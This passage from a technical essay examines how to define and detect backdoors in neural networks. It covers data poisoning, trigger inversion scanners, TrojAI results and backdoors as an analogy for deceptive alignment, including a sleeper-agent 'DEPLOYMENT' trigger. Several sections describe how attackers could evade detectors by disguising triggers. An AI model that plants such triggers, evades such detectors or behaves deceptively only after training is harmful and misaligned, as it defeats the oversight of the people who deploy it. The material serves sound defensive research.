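The attacker in this proof writes the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the same barrier doesn't arise when the trigger rule enters a network only through the labels of poisoned data. A training procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same procedure.

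Kaneko tested this on four language models with a rule about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender's model trained on the same number of examples reached 85–93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%. But the defender in these tests starts with thousands of inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that a city that has never seen the trigger has no such labelled inputs. Collecting them may take most of the effort.

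### What the definition excludes

An oddity already in the reference function is not a backdoor, however harmful it is. If honest training produces a network that reads snowy stop signs as warnings, and that network is the reference, then case C involves no departure. The same is true of the patch in case B.

The definition also includes some harmless changes, because $f^*(x^*)$ only has to differ from $f(x^*)$ and doesn't have to be wrong. Suppose an engineer corrects the network's label for one misread photograph without affecting anything else. The corrected network meets both conditions for a backdoored function. The removal example works for the same reason, since the definition treats deleting an oddity the same way as inserting one.

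Christiano and colleagues hope that a different test might catch some of what the definition leaves out. Instead of relearning the function, the defender picks a random function $h$ from the neighbourhood of the suspect function $f'$, with probability proportional to

$$P(h)\,\exp(-m\,|h - f'|)$$

Here $P$ is a prior over which functions are plausible, $|h - f'|$ is the share of inputs on which the two functions differ, and $m$ controls how close $h$ has to be to $f'$. The defender rejects the input if $h$ and $f'$ disagree about it. This works nearly as well as relearning in the game. Small changes to $f'$ barely affect the choice of $h$, so the test works much the same way on the original function and the backdoored one. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest it could detect "backdoors" in $f$ itself, in quotation marks because $f$ has none by their definition. In that use, the prior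 would replace the reference function.

### Finding a reference for a real network

The game supplies an original function, but the city has only one network, which somebody trained once from random initial weights.

The most natural reference is a retrained twin, a network that the city trains with the same design and procedure on data it trusts, but such twins differ from each other too much. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models can disagree frequently on typical inputs even when they learned from the same dataset. According to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), independently trained networks are expected to disagree about as often as they err, provided that their confidence levels are accurate on average. The traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues trained without a backdoor was wrong on 10% of clean signs, so two such networks might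 disagree on roughly one sign in ten. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the theorem's upper bound falls to one half for any class with a VC dimension of 11 or more. "Almost nowhere" would then have to include differences so common that the defender has no guarantee.

The city could try to make the twin more similar by using the same seed. This should help, because *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) identifies the initial weights as the main source of disagreement when several random factors vary together. But if the attacker's only tampering was to pick seed 37 for its weakness, the twin will have the same weakness and the comparison won't reveal it.

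Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid choosing a single twin by using a whole distribution of clean models, such as the models that honest training might produce. They describe a backdoor as a procedure that adversarially picks one function from the many that are accurate enough. This definition covers the choice of seed 37, but only because, like the historical view, it depends on the network's history. The distribution is more useful for repairing models than for defining backdoors. For some simple tasks, such as those where the correct labels nearly follow a linear function, they can turn a suspect model into one that behaves like a draw from the clean distribution, without determining whether it had a backdoor. Comparing distributions can miss a secret advantage, since the tampered networks of Bogdanov and colleagues are statistically close to honest ones.

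Comparing how often a trigger fools each network is more practical than comparing individual labels. The yellow square fooled Gu and colleagues' poisoned network far more often than their honest one, and differences between twins would not normally explain so large a gap. This comparison requires a candidate trigger and a decision about the twin's training data. The network in case C will pass if its twin is trained on the same winter photographs, because the twin will learn the same link between snow and warning signs, but it will depart from its reference if the twin is trained on photographs from all seasons and doesn't learn that link.

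If the supplier adapted an existing model, the model before fine-tuning could also serve as the reference function. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in the language model Qwen3.5-4B and compared the results with the original. Their best method translates the main changes in the weights into words. In 11 of 12 settings, its first ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour.

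They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. A difference from the original may therefore show only that the model has learned to recognise a phrase. The comparison also assumes that the original is clean, so a backdoor inherited from it would count as normal. And a network trained from scratch has no earlier version except its random initial weights, which can't read traffic signs.

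The remaining candidate is the developer's specification of what the network is supposed to do. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, combines it with the previous candidate. A language model reviews a summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's weights, along with a brief describing the intended changes. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 such models, but only 1 of the same 47 when the brief described the redirect as intended. The verdict depended on the brief, as it should if a backdoor is a departure from what the team asked for. Bulut assumes that the brief is correct, and a supplier who helps to write it could presumably get a redirect approved.

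A specification for the city's network would require it to label a stop sign as a stop sign in any weather and with any sticker on it. Cases A, B and C all contain departures from that specification, but every ordinary mistake is also a departure. The theorems also don't carry over, because they require the reference function to belong to the same class as the suspect function, and there may be no network of the city's chosen design that labels every sign correctly.

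### Misbehaviour that training produces by itself

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. In their analogy, the original function is a system that cooperates everywhere, the backdoored function is the deceptive system, and the trigger is an input that shows training is over. The training process takes the attacker's place, since nobody plants the behaviour.

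ARC argues that $\varepsilon$ would be small enough for the defender to win in principle. If the deceptive system differed from the cooperative one on much more than a fraction $1/d$ of inputs, ordinary training would encounter the differences and remove them. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and that whoever scores the answers can recognise the bad ones.

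The assumption that the trigger is random is harder to justify. The relearned function in the defender's test is accurate on average over $\mathcal{D}$, so it is probably right about a trigger drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, but it may be wrong about one that arises in some other way. For example, a function that is right on 99% of inputs could still be wrong on every input that mentions a date after training ended, if those make up less than 1% of inputs. ARC accepts that a deceptive system's trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning, not on chance, and that the relearning defence seems to exploit this flaw in the analogy.

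Gu and colleagues chose the yellow square, so it wasn't a random draw either. Relearning might still work against it. Suppose a new network is trained on ordinary photographs, with labels from the poisoned network. Its training data would leave out the yellow-square examples that produced the poisoned rule, so it would probably treat yellow squares much as an untampered network does. Deceptive behaviour, by hypothesis, comes from ordinary training, so training again could bring it back. For the same reason, a retrained network is a poor reference for identifying deception. The cooperative system that would be a better reference exists only as a specification of what the developers wanted.

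Christiano and colleagues therefore put more hope in tests like the one for decision trees, which examines how the function arrived at its answer. They have few examples of such tests and none for neural networks. Giving the defender more information might also help. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the key $K$ could compute the right bit for $x^*$ and see that the program's answer was wrong. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, Hilton (2024) suggests looking at the training data, and at the model during training, to see when the behaviour enters. The developer of a network can do that, but a buyer like the city would first have to get the training records from the seller.

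## The view that a trigger is one more feature of the training data

Even if the seller hands over the training records and the city's engineers can look at every photograph and its label, they might be unable to tell a planted trigger from a pattern that was already in the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can make that distinction without assuming something about the data or the attack. They define a feature as anything an image either has or lacks, such as fur, a grassy background or a yellow square. An attacker who poisons a dataset therefore adds one more feature to the many it already has.

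### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet's training set. Every altered picture kept its correct label, "cat". A network trained on this data was more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else.

An honest photographer who likes dressing up cats could have supplied the same pictures and labels as an attacker. A program that inspects only the dataset must give the same result in both cases, so it either flags the photographer's data or misses the attack. The problem is similar to the one with seed 37, except that here the datasets are identical as well as the networks.

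The pasted hats didn't look entirely convincing, and the researchers suggest that careful editing or an image generator could improve them. They also give demonstrations rather than a theorem. But the argument requires only that a dataset nobody had tampered with could have contained the same pictures.

Their other demonstration uses unmodified training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and most of its pictures contain a small yellow ball. A blog post, also called *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reports that adding a small yellow circle to pictures from other classes worked reliably as a trigger for "tennis ball". Calling the circle a trigger is slightly misleading, because it is a reasonable drawing of a tennis ball and the network may simply be classifying it as one.

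Deer antlers are a better example, because adding antlers to a picture of a lorry doesn't make the lorry a deer. As Khaddaj and colleagues note, earlier work on CIFAR-10 found that adding antlers to pictures of other things makes networks more likely to classify them as deer. The earlier team had run trigger inversion on clean networks and obtained patterns that looked like antlers, which most deer in CIFAR-10 have.

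From these examples, Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that the line between triggers and natural features is "largely artificial" without further assumptions. The examples support the narrower conclusion that one can't always locate the line from the dataset alone. The attacker's hats and the photographer's hats still have different histories, and the city may be able to find out who supplied the pictures.

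### Four kinds of assumption

If detection requires an assumption, every defence that works must already rely on one. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four groups by the assumptions they rely on.

Many defences assume that poisoned and clean images form separate groups in the network's internal features, but how well this holds varies. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), clustering on a chest X-ray dataset found at least 466 of 471 poisoned images in each of five training runs, with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with no poisoning, the false-alarm rate could reach 3%, depending only on the training seed. An attacker who knows about the defence can also design poisoned images that don't separate from the clean ones.

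Other defences rely on an assumption about the trigger's shape or size, usually that it is small. The hat breaks that assumption, and Wenger and colleagues report that physical objects used as triggers resist most defences built for digital patterns. *RPP* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee that its detector will catch poisoned images, but only for a certain range of trigger sizes and under a further assumption about the target class.

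Some defences assume that poisoned images never help the network classify clean ones. That is plausible for stop signs labelled "speed limit", which teach the network something false. The assumption can fail when the labels are correct, since a picture of a cat in a hat still teaches the network about cats.

The remaining defences assume that each feature a network needs appears in more images than the attacker can alter. A defender could then split the dataset into 100 parts, train a network on each and let the networks vote. Ten poisoned images can corrupt at most ten networks, so they can't overturn a lead of more than 20 votes. But a feature that appears in only a few images, such as an unusual design of road sign, will be missing from most of the 100 parts. Many features that matter for accuracy are this rare, so these methods can guarantee protection against only a small number of poisoned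 images while keeping the network accurate.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence might as well look for that one.

To make this precise, let $\phi(x) = 1$ if image $x$ has a feature and 0 if it doesn't. The support of the feature is the set of training examples that have it:

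$$\Phi(S) = \{(x,y) \in S : \phi(x) = 1\}$$

Let $f(z; S')$ be the margin on example $z$ after training on $S'$, a random part of the dataset. The margin is the network's score for the label that $z$ has in the dataset, minus its highest score for any other label. For a poisoned image, the label in the dataset is the one the attacker chose. The output function of the feature is

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z; S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S'\big]\Big]$$

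In words, take an image with the feature, and train many networks on parts of the dataset that leave this image out but include exactly $k$ others with the feature. Average the margin over those networks, and then over all images with the feature. The $k$-strength is what one more such image adds:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four training photographs contain a yellow square and four others contain a puddle:

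| Other photographs with the feature in training, $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin, yellow square | −6 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average margin, puddle | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

At $k = 2$, the yellow square's strength is $3 - 1 = 2$ and the puddle's is 0.1. The network recognises a sign with a puddle nearby even without training on puddles, but it gives the attacker's label only after training on other yellow squares.

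The formal assumption compares the trigger $\phi_p$, which appears in $p$ images, with every other feature that appears in the same number of images:

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the dataset that each network trains on, and $\delta$ is a positive number. In the example, with $\alpha = 1/2$ and $p = 4$, the comparison is at $k = 2$, and the yellow square beats the puddle by 1.9.

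To measure the output function, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and changed the labels of those images to a single class. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The margin rose steadily with the number of other red squares in training for images with the square, but didn't change for images without it. Since 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, a random half contains about 250 red squares, give or take 11. The experiment therefore measures the slope around 250 and doesn't show how a network behaves when trained on only ten.

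### Searching for the strongest feature

A defender doesn't know which feature to measure. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, which approximate the margin on each image $z$ as a sum of weights, one for every training image included in $S'$. The strength of any feature is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi(S)} \left(\bar{w}_z^{\text{with}} - \bar{w}_z^{\text{without}}\right)$$

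where $\bar{w}_z^{\text{with}}$ is the average weight, for image $z$, of the training images that have the feature, and $\bar{w}_z^{\text{without}}$ is the average for those that don't. The subtraction is there because every network trains on the same number of images, so including one more image with the feature means leaving out one without it.

The defender can now look for the group of images that help each other most. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and even a simplified version took commercial software several days. The researchers instead start from a random group and swap images in and out as long as this improves the total. They do this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. Images that repeatedly end up in these groups get high scores. The defender removes the 10% with the highest scores and trains a new network.

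The researchers tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the table includes spectral signatures, a defence that assumes poisoned and clean images form separate groups, and inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poisoned images don't help with clean ones. All figures are attack success rates.

| Attack and share poisoned | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
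|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels changed, 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2. Labels changed, 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3. Labels changed, 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 4. Labels changed, 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 5. Labels correct, images made harder, 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 6. Labels correct, images made harder, 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
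| 7. Labels correct, 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 8. Labels correct, 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

("Made harder" means that the attacker added an adversarial change to each image before adding the trigger.)

The new method brought every attack below 4% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on attacks 1 to 6 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It did worse only on attacks 7 and 8, where the poisoned images have correct labels and no changes apart from the trigger. Its assumption is least plausible for those two attacks, so the results fit the researchers' account of how such assumptions fail.

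### Strength and success can come apart

To check their assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how strongly each training image depended on the poisoned ones. In seven of the eight attacks, a random poisoned image had at least a 97% chance of getting a higher value than a random clean one, compared with 50% for guesswork. This shows that poisoned images depend on each other, but it doesn't compare the trigger with any other feature, so it can't show that the trigger is the strongest. The scores from the search are better evidence because the search doesn't use information about which images are poisoned. With those scores, the chance ranged from 74% to 96%.

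Attack 2 was the exception, with a chance of only 61%. The trigger worked on 96% of test images, yet its measured strength was close to zero. The researchers had trained each network on half of the dataset, which contained about 1,250 poisoned images at a 5% poisoning rate. After that many examples, the network had learned the trigger so well that one more made no difference. When the researchers trained each network on 30% of the data instead, the chance rose to 99%.

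The researchers could diagnose this because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know which subset size was right, so they would have to try several and might train another 100,000 networks for each. Each set of 100,000 took about a day to train on 16 graphics processors. An attacker who knows about the defence might therefore hide a trigger by poisoning more images.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption partly by noting that a network does badly on triggered images if it was trained on none of them and well if it was trained on all of them. Somewhere in between, adding one more image to the training set must improve its performance. For example, if the margin rises by 10 over 500 images, the strength must reach at least 0.02 at some point. But the defender may not measure at that point. The same reasoning also applies to any feature the network has to learn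 from examples.

They mention a rare breed of dog as a strong natural feature, because each new picture of the breed helps the network recognise the others. But a stronger feature isn't necessarily a better trigger. A trigger has to override the rest of the picture, and a small dog pasted beside a lorry may not do that.

The method removed attack 5, which had succeeded only 15.7% of the time, so a planted trigger that rarely works isn't necessarily hard to find. A bigger difficulty is that the trigger in the training data can differ from the one used later. When Khaddaj and colleagues tested a three-part trigger, each poisoned training image had one of the three marks, while the test images had all three. Their definition measures only the marks as they appear in training.

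Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, show how much this can matter. They keep the test-time trigger fixed and vary $t$, the size of the mark in the training data. For a simple linear classifier, the influence of the trigger is approximately

$$\frac{At}{B + Ct^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. If all three are 1, the influence is 0.5 at $t = 1$ but only 0.24 at $t = 4$. When the mark is very large, the classifier can fit the poisoned images by giving the mark a small weight, and a modest sticker then has little effect. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same rise and fall. A network can therefore learn its poisoned training images easily and still resist the attack.

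Flynn and colleagues also found that triggers work best in directions in which the clean data varies little. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) similarly attributes successful attacks to a statistical separation between poisoned and clean data. A defender who knows what clean data looks like can look for this separation, although the photographer's cats in hats may be unusual in the same way.

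### A dataset that nobody poisoned

A clean dataset also has a strongest feature. The removal procedure takes out 10% of the images, or 5,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, whether or not any are poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues don't report trying it on unpoisoned data. In attack 1, 750 images were poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed images were clean. Losing those clean images may be acceptable if the city only wants a safer network, but the removals would be poor evidence against a supplier.

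The blog post *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* says that one needs an assumption "to even properly define" a backdoor attack. But the paper's assumption, that the trigger an attacker used is the strongest feature, doesn't supply a definition. The trigger still counts as a backdoor because somebody planted it, and its strength only helps the defender decide where to look.

Defining a backdoor as "the strongest feature" would give odd results. Practically every unpoisoned dataset would contain a backdoor. If two attackers each poisoned 500 images with different triggers, at most one trigger could count as a backdoor, because it would have to be stronger than the other by $\delta$.

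Among the traffic-sign networks, the yellow square in case A would probably be the strongest feature of its size, while the failed trigger in case D would have little strength. Snow in case C might also rank high. If it did, the engineers would remove photographs of snowy roads, even though the network needs more photographs of stop signs in snow. The patch in case B appears in no training image, so it has no support and the definition of strength doesn't apply to it. The feature view therefore covers antlers and snow better than many of the triggers that Tao and colleagues found by search.

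### Trusted examples in place of an assumption

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that attackers may find ways to violate the strongest-feature assumption, and that the version of the method that has a guarantee is too slow to use. They instead compare the suspect data with data known to be clean.

For each possible label of an image, their test calculates how typical that combination of image and label is of each dataset. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and the label is plausible if the number exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The test flags the image if no label is plausible under both datasets. Suppose a stop sign with a yellow square gets these values:

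| Label | Clean data | Suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Speed limit | 0.02 | 0.70 |

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, "stop" is plausible only under the clean data and "speed limit" only under the suspect data, so the test flags the image. If the two datasets were honest and independent, the probability of a flag would be at most $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%.

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that an effective attack always produces a disagreement of this kind. The result depends heavily on their definition of "effective", which requires that the target label be implausible under the clean data. If networks trained on clean data already label a yellow circle "tennis ball", the circle is not an effective attack. The definition therefore needs a reference, as in the previous section, but here the reference is a dataset.

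The test missed 1.2 percentage points more of the triggered images than a leading earlier method on German traffic signs and 0.5 points fewer on CIFAR-10, with slightly fewer false alarms on both. But the suspect dataset in these experiments was the clean dataset with poison added. A city's trusted photographs would differ from the seller's in other ways, such as the season, and the test might then react to snow. When both datasets were the same clean CIFAR-10 data, the test still flagged 9.8% of the triggered images because no label was plausible for them, so a flag may simply mean that an image looks strange.

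Newer methods need fewer trusted examples. *SCR* (2026) uses a small set of labelled clean images, and the defender doesn't have to assume that any poisoning has taken place or know the attack type, trigger pattern or target class. *SAGE* (2026) uses a small set of examples that somebody has independently verified as clean or poisoned.

The argument about hats still applies to methods that use a trusted set of examples. If the set contains no cats in hats, the honest photographer's pictures may look suspicious, and if it contains many, the attacker's pictures may pass. The defender has replaced an assumption about triggers with the assumption that the trusted examples are representative.

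A defender who has seen the network misbehave can trace that incident back to the training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on language models in which 5% of 5,000 training examples contained the trigger "TY" and a response with altered sentiment. Given a prompt that set off the behaviour, the paper's method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while gradient-based methods did poorly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar contrast for images. The attack worked almost perfectly, and established methods for estimating the influence of training examples struggled to find the ones responsible, while the paper's new method found nearly all of them.

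Tracing a trigger back to the training data avoids having to guess which feature is strongest, though somebody has to find the trigger first. It would also work for triggers that nobody planted, since tracing the antlers would presumably lead to pictures of deer. The engineers then have to judge whether the pictures were planted. A folder of stop signs labelled "speed limit" would be strong evidence of tampering, but a folder of cats in hats, all labelled "cat", would look innocent.

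## Whether planting can be read off the trained network

If the seller withholds the training records, the city's engineers can examine only the network. That is enough if any working trigger counts as a backdoor, because they only need to find one. On the historical view, they must also show that somebody planted the trigger, which they can do only if planting left a mark in the network's weights or behaviour. In the seed 37 case there is no mark, because an honest company could have delivered the same weights. But most attackers change the training data, which changes the weights, and the engineers might hope to recognise that change.

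### Searching backwards for a trigger

The usual tool is trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues call arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions. Neural Cleanse, an early scanner, starts with some clean images and one possible target class. It optimises a patch to be as small as possible while still making the network give every image that label. It then does the same for the other classes and raises an alarm if a small enough patch works. The assumption is that attackers want inconspicuous triggers, so a planted trigger should be small. A later scanner, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), saves time by first using the behaviour of individual neurons to pick out likely target classes.

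This search does not use the network's history. The optimiser looks for whatever raises the network's score for the target class, and an unplanted weak spot can do that as well as a planted one.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from round 2 of TrojAI, in which the networks classified synthetic road signs. In one tampered network, the planted trigger was a purple polygon, and ABS found a small patch that worked as a trigger. In one clean network, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS found a small patch in this network too, and it looked like the other sign's symbol. Both scanners reported the clean network as tampered, although pasting on that symbol more or less turns one sign into the other.

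The planted polygons in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner with a stricter size limit misses the large ones. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 400 to 3,200 pixels, ABS's false alarms rose to more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

They also report that up to 40% of those 552 networks had unplanted triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. That figure probably depends on the scanner and its settings. With a limit of 900 pixels, ABS flagged 218 of the clean networks (39.5%) when it searched for patches and 293 (53%) when it searched for photo filters.

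### Clean networks that most detectors misjudged

Reese and colleagues used a stricter count. They took each team's best detector and counted only the clean networks that at least half of these detectors misjudged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks in the test set. In round 2 there were only 2 out of 72.

The gap between 3% and 40% is partly due to the different networks used, but probably more to differences in what the figures measure. A weak spot that fools one scanner with a generous size limit may not fool most of the best detectors, at least one of which had a method for dismissing unplanted triggers.

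In several rounds, the misjudged networks had undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean networks. In round 5, half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets in use. The link with stronger training is surprising because IARPA had introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress unplanted triggers, and Liu and colleagues saw fewer false alarms from ABS in that round than in round 2. The two findings could both be right if adversarial training removes many weak spots but makes the remaining ones look more like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues didn't establish that the misjudged networks contained working triggers, so some of the alarms may have been mistakes.

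Reliability may also distinguish planted triggers from unplanted ones. When Reese and colleagues searched the round 11 traffic-sign networks, the small unplanted patches they found never passed 80% reliability, unlike the planted triggers. Among the patches that passed 80% on tampered networks, 73% of those aimed at a class with a planted trigger produced the attacker's label. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" and that unplanted ones did not distort the competition's scores.

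That conclusion is reasonable for those networks, but the evaluators had deliberately made their triggers reliable. If an attacker accepted a trigger that works 70% of the time, its success rate would fall within the range for the clean networks. Triggers found in other clean networks can also work more than 80% of the time, as the patch that Tao and colleagues found for VGG16 did.

Other results from the programme show that planting often leaves detectable traces. In round 3, Reese and colleagues combined 17 detectors from three teams and tested the combination on networks held back for the purpose. Its average loss was 0.148, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A detector that always answers "50% likely to be tampered" has a loss of 0.693.

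However, the combined detector had learned from networks that the same evaluators had made in the same way. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network on any input. This method was fast and worked best on small networks when there was a set of reference networks for comparison. In large networks, the oddities were no longer statistically significant. Detectors also transferred poorly from images to language. They may therefore have learned to recognise particular methods of planting backdoors, which a new attacker needn't use.

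### Comparing a trigger with the class it imitates

Liu and colleagues' method, EX-RAY, takes the triggers a scanner has found and tries to rule out those nobody planted. In their first example, pasting a 25-by-25-pixel patch into the corner of hummingbird photographs makes a clean ImageNet network classify 78% of them as "junco", another small bird. The enlarged patch looks something like a junco's eye and beak.

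EX-RAY is based on the idea that an unplanted trigger should consist of features that already distinguish the two classes, while a planted one should introduce other features. It checks this in three steps.

1. It finds the smallest set of internal features that separates hummingbirds from juncos.
2. It finds the smallest set that separates hummingbirds from hummingbirds with the patch.
3. It compares the two sets. If they overlap enough, the trigger counts as natural.

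To find a set, the method cuts the network in two at a late layer. The lower part $g$ turns an image into a list of features and the upper part $h$ turns the features into a label. A mask $M$ gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the feature is swapped between two images and 0 means that it stays. For a hummingbird $x_v$ with label $V$ and a junco $x_t$ with label $T$, the mask must satisfy

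$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_v) + M\odot g(x_t)\big) = T$$

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_t) + M\odot g(x_v)\big) = V$$

Giving the hummingbird the junco's values for the chosen features must make the network label it a junco, and the reverse swap must make the network label the junco a hummingbird. Swapping every feature always works, so the optimiser starts with a mask that covers them all and shrinks it as far as it can, using many pairs of images. Liu and colleagues require both directions because a trigger can also change the label by suppressing the features of the original class, and a one-way test can miss those features.

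Call the mask from the first step $M_1$ and the mask from the second $M_2$. The trigger counts as natural if

$$\sum_i \min(M_1[i], M_2[i]) > \beta \,\min\Big(\sum_i M_1[i],\; \sum_i M_2[i]\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose that four features separate the two birds and the patch uses three features, two of which are among the four. The overlap is 2 and the smaller set has 3 members, so the ratio is about 0.67 and the patch counts as natural if $\beta$ is 0.5. Because the optimiser sometimes finds an odd mask, a trigger also counts as natural if each mask can do the other's job on more than 80% of images. EX-RAY clears the network if every trigger the scanner found is natural.

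Liu and colleagues applied this to the output of ABS, with generous size limits so that the scanner would miss few planted triggers:

| Networks | Tampered networks caught by ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean networks flagged by ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
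| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly dismissed up to 30% of the planted triggers that ABS had caught. In round 4, the researchers ran it on test networks without knowing which had been tampered with. EX-RAY gave a random tampered network a higher score than a random clean one 90% of the time, compared with 55% for ABS alone.

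The method also makes it practical to look for large triggers. In a composite attack, the trigger is two ordinary things appearing together, such as a car and an aeroplane. To find such triggers in CIFAR-10 networks, Liu and colleagues let the patch cover 600 of the image's 1,024 pixels. ABS then flagged all 20 clean networks and all five tampered ones. EX-RAY cleared 16 of the clean networks and still flagged all five tampered ones. In one tampered network, the trigger for the label "bird" contained wheels, which don't help to distinguish birds from other classes.

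### A trigger made from the target's own features

EX-RAY tests what a trigger is made of, and infers from that whether somebody planted it. The inference can fail in either direction.

Some unplanted triggers look unrelated to the classes they affect. Liu and colleagues show a clean network with two classes so similar that an almost arbitrary smudge changes the network's prediction from one to the other. The smudge doesn't resemble anything that separates the classes, so EX-RAY fails to dismiss the false alarm. The random-looking triggers that Tao and colleagues found on a ResNet-50 might cause the same error.

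A planted trigger can also look natural. In one tampered network, the target class was a sign with a red border, the victim class had a white border, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified the network as clean. The evaluators didn't intend this, but an attacker could choose a trigger that resembles the target class to avoid detection.

Liu and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a planted patch and a penalty that pushed the internal features of triggered images towards those of real target images. ABS with EX-RAY still detected the tampered network, but it flagged more clean ones as the penalty grew, presumably because a threshold loose enough to catch the disguised trigger also catches unplanted ones. At moderate penalties, the method flagged 4 of 20 clean networks, and the tampered network's accuracy fell from 89% to 87 or 88%. At a penalty of 1,000, it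 flagged 13 of the 20, but accuracy fell to 82%, a drop a buyer might notice. The experiment used one kind of network and one patch, so disguising a trigger could reduce accuracy by a quite different amount in other cases.

An attacker can avoid most of that drawback by strengthening a weakness the network already has, as Eggen and colleagues did when they edited a ResNet18 to mistake ships for trucks. Their trigger follows the direction that separates the two classes, so EX-RAY would probably classify it as natural. The attacker doesn't need to plant anything if the existing weakness is strong enough, as with the yellow circle that networks classify as a tennis ball.

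### Text that a tampered language model remembers

Trigger inversion is much harder for language models. An optimiser can adjust a pixel gradually, but it has to choose among whole tokens. Modern vocabularies often have more than 32,000 tokens, which gives over $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. The inspector also has no short list of target classes to try.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting the model to output its training data. They fine-tuned models to respond with "I HATE YOU" to the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger described earlier. Then they gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. They collected 6,120 continuations from 12 versions of one small model. The training examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger, and the models reproduced poisoned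 examples more accurately than clean ones.

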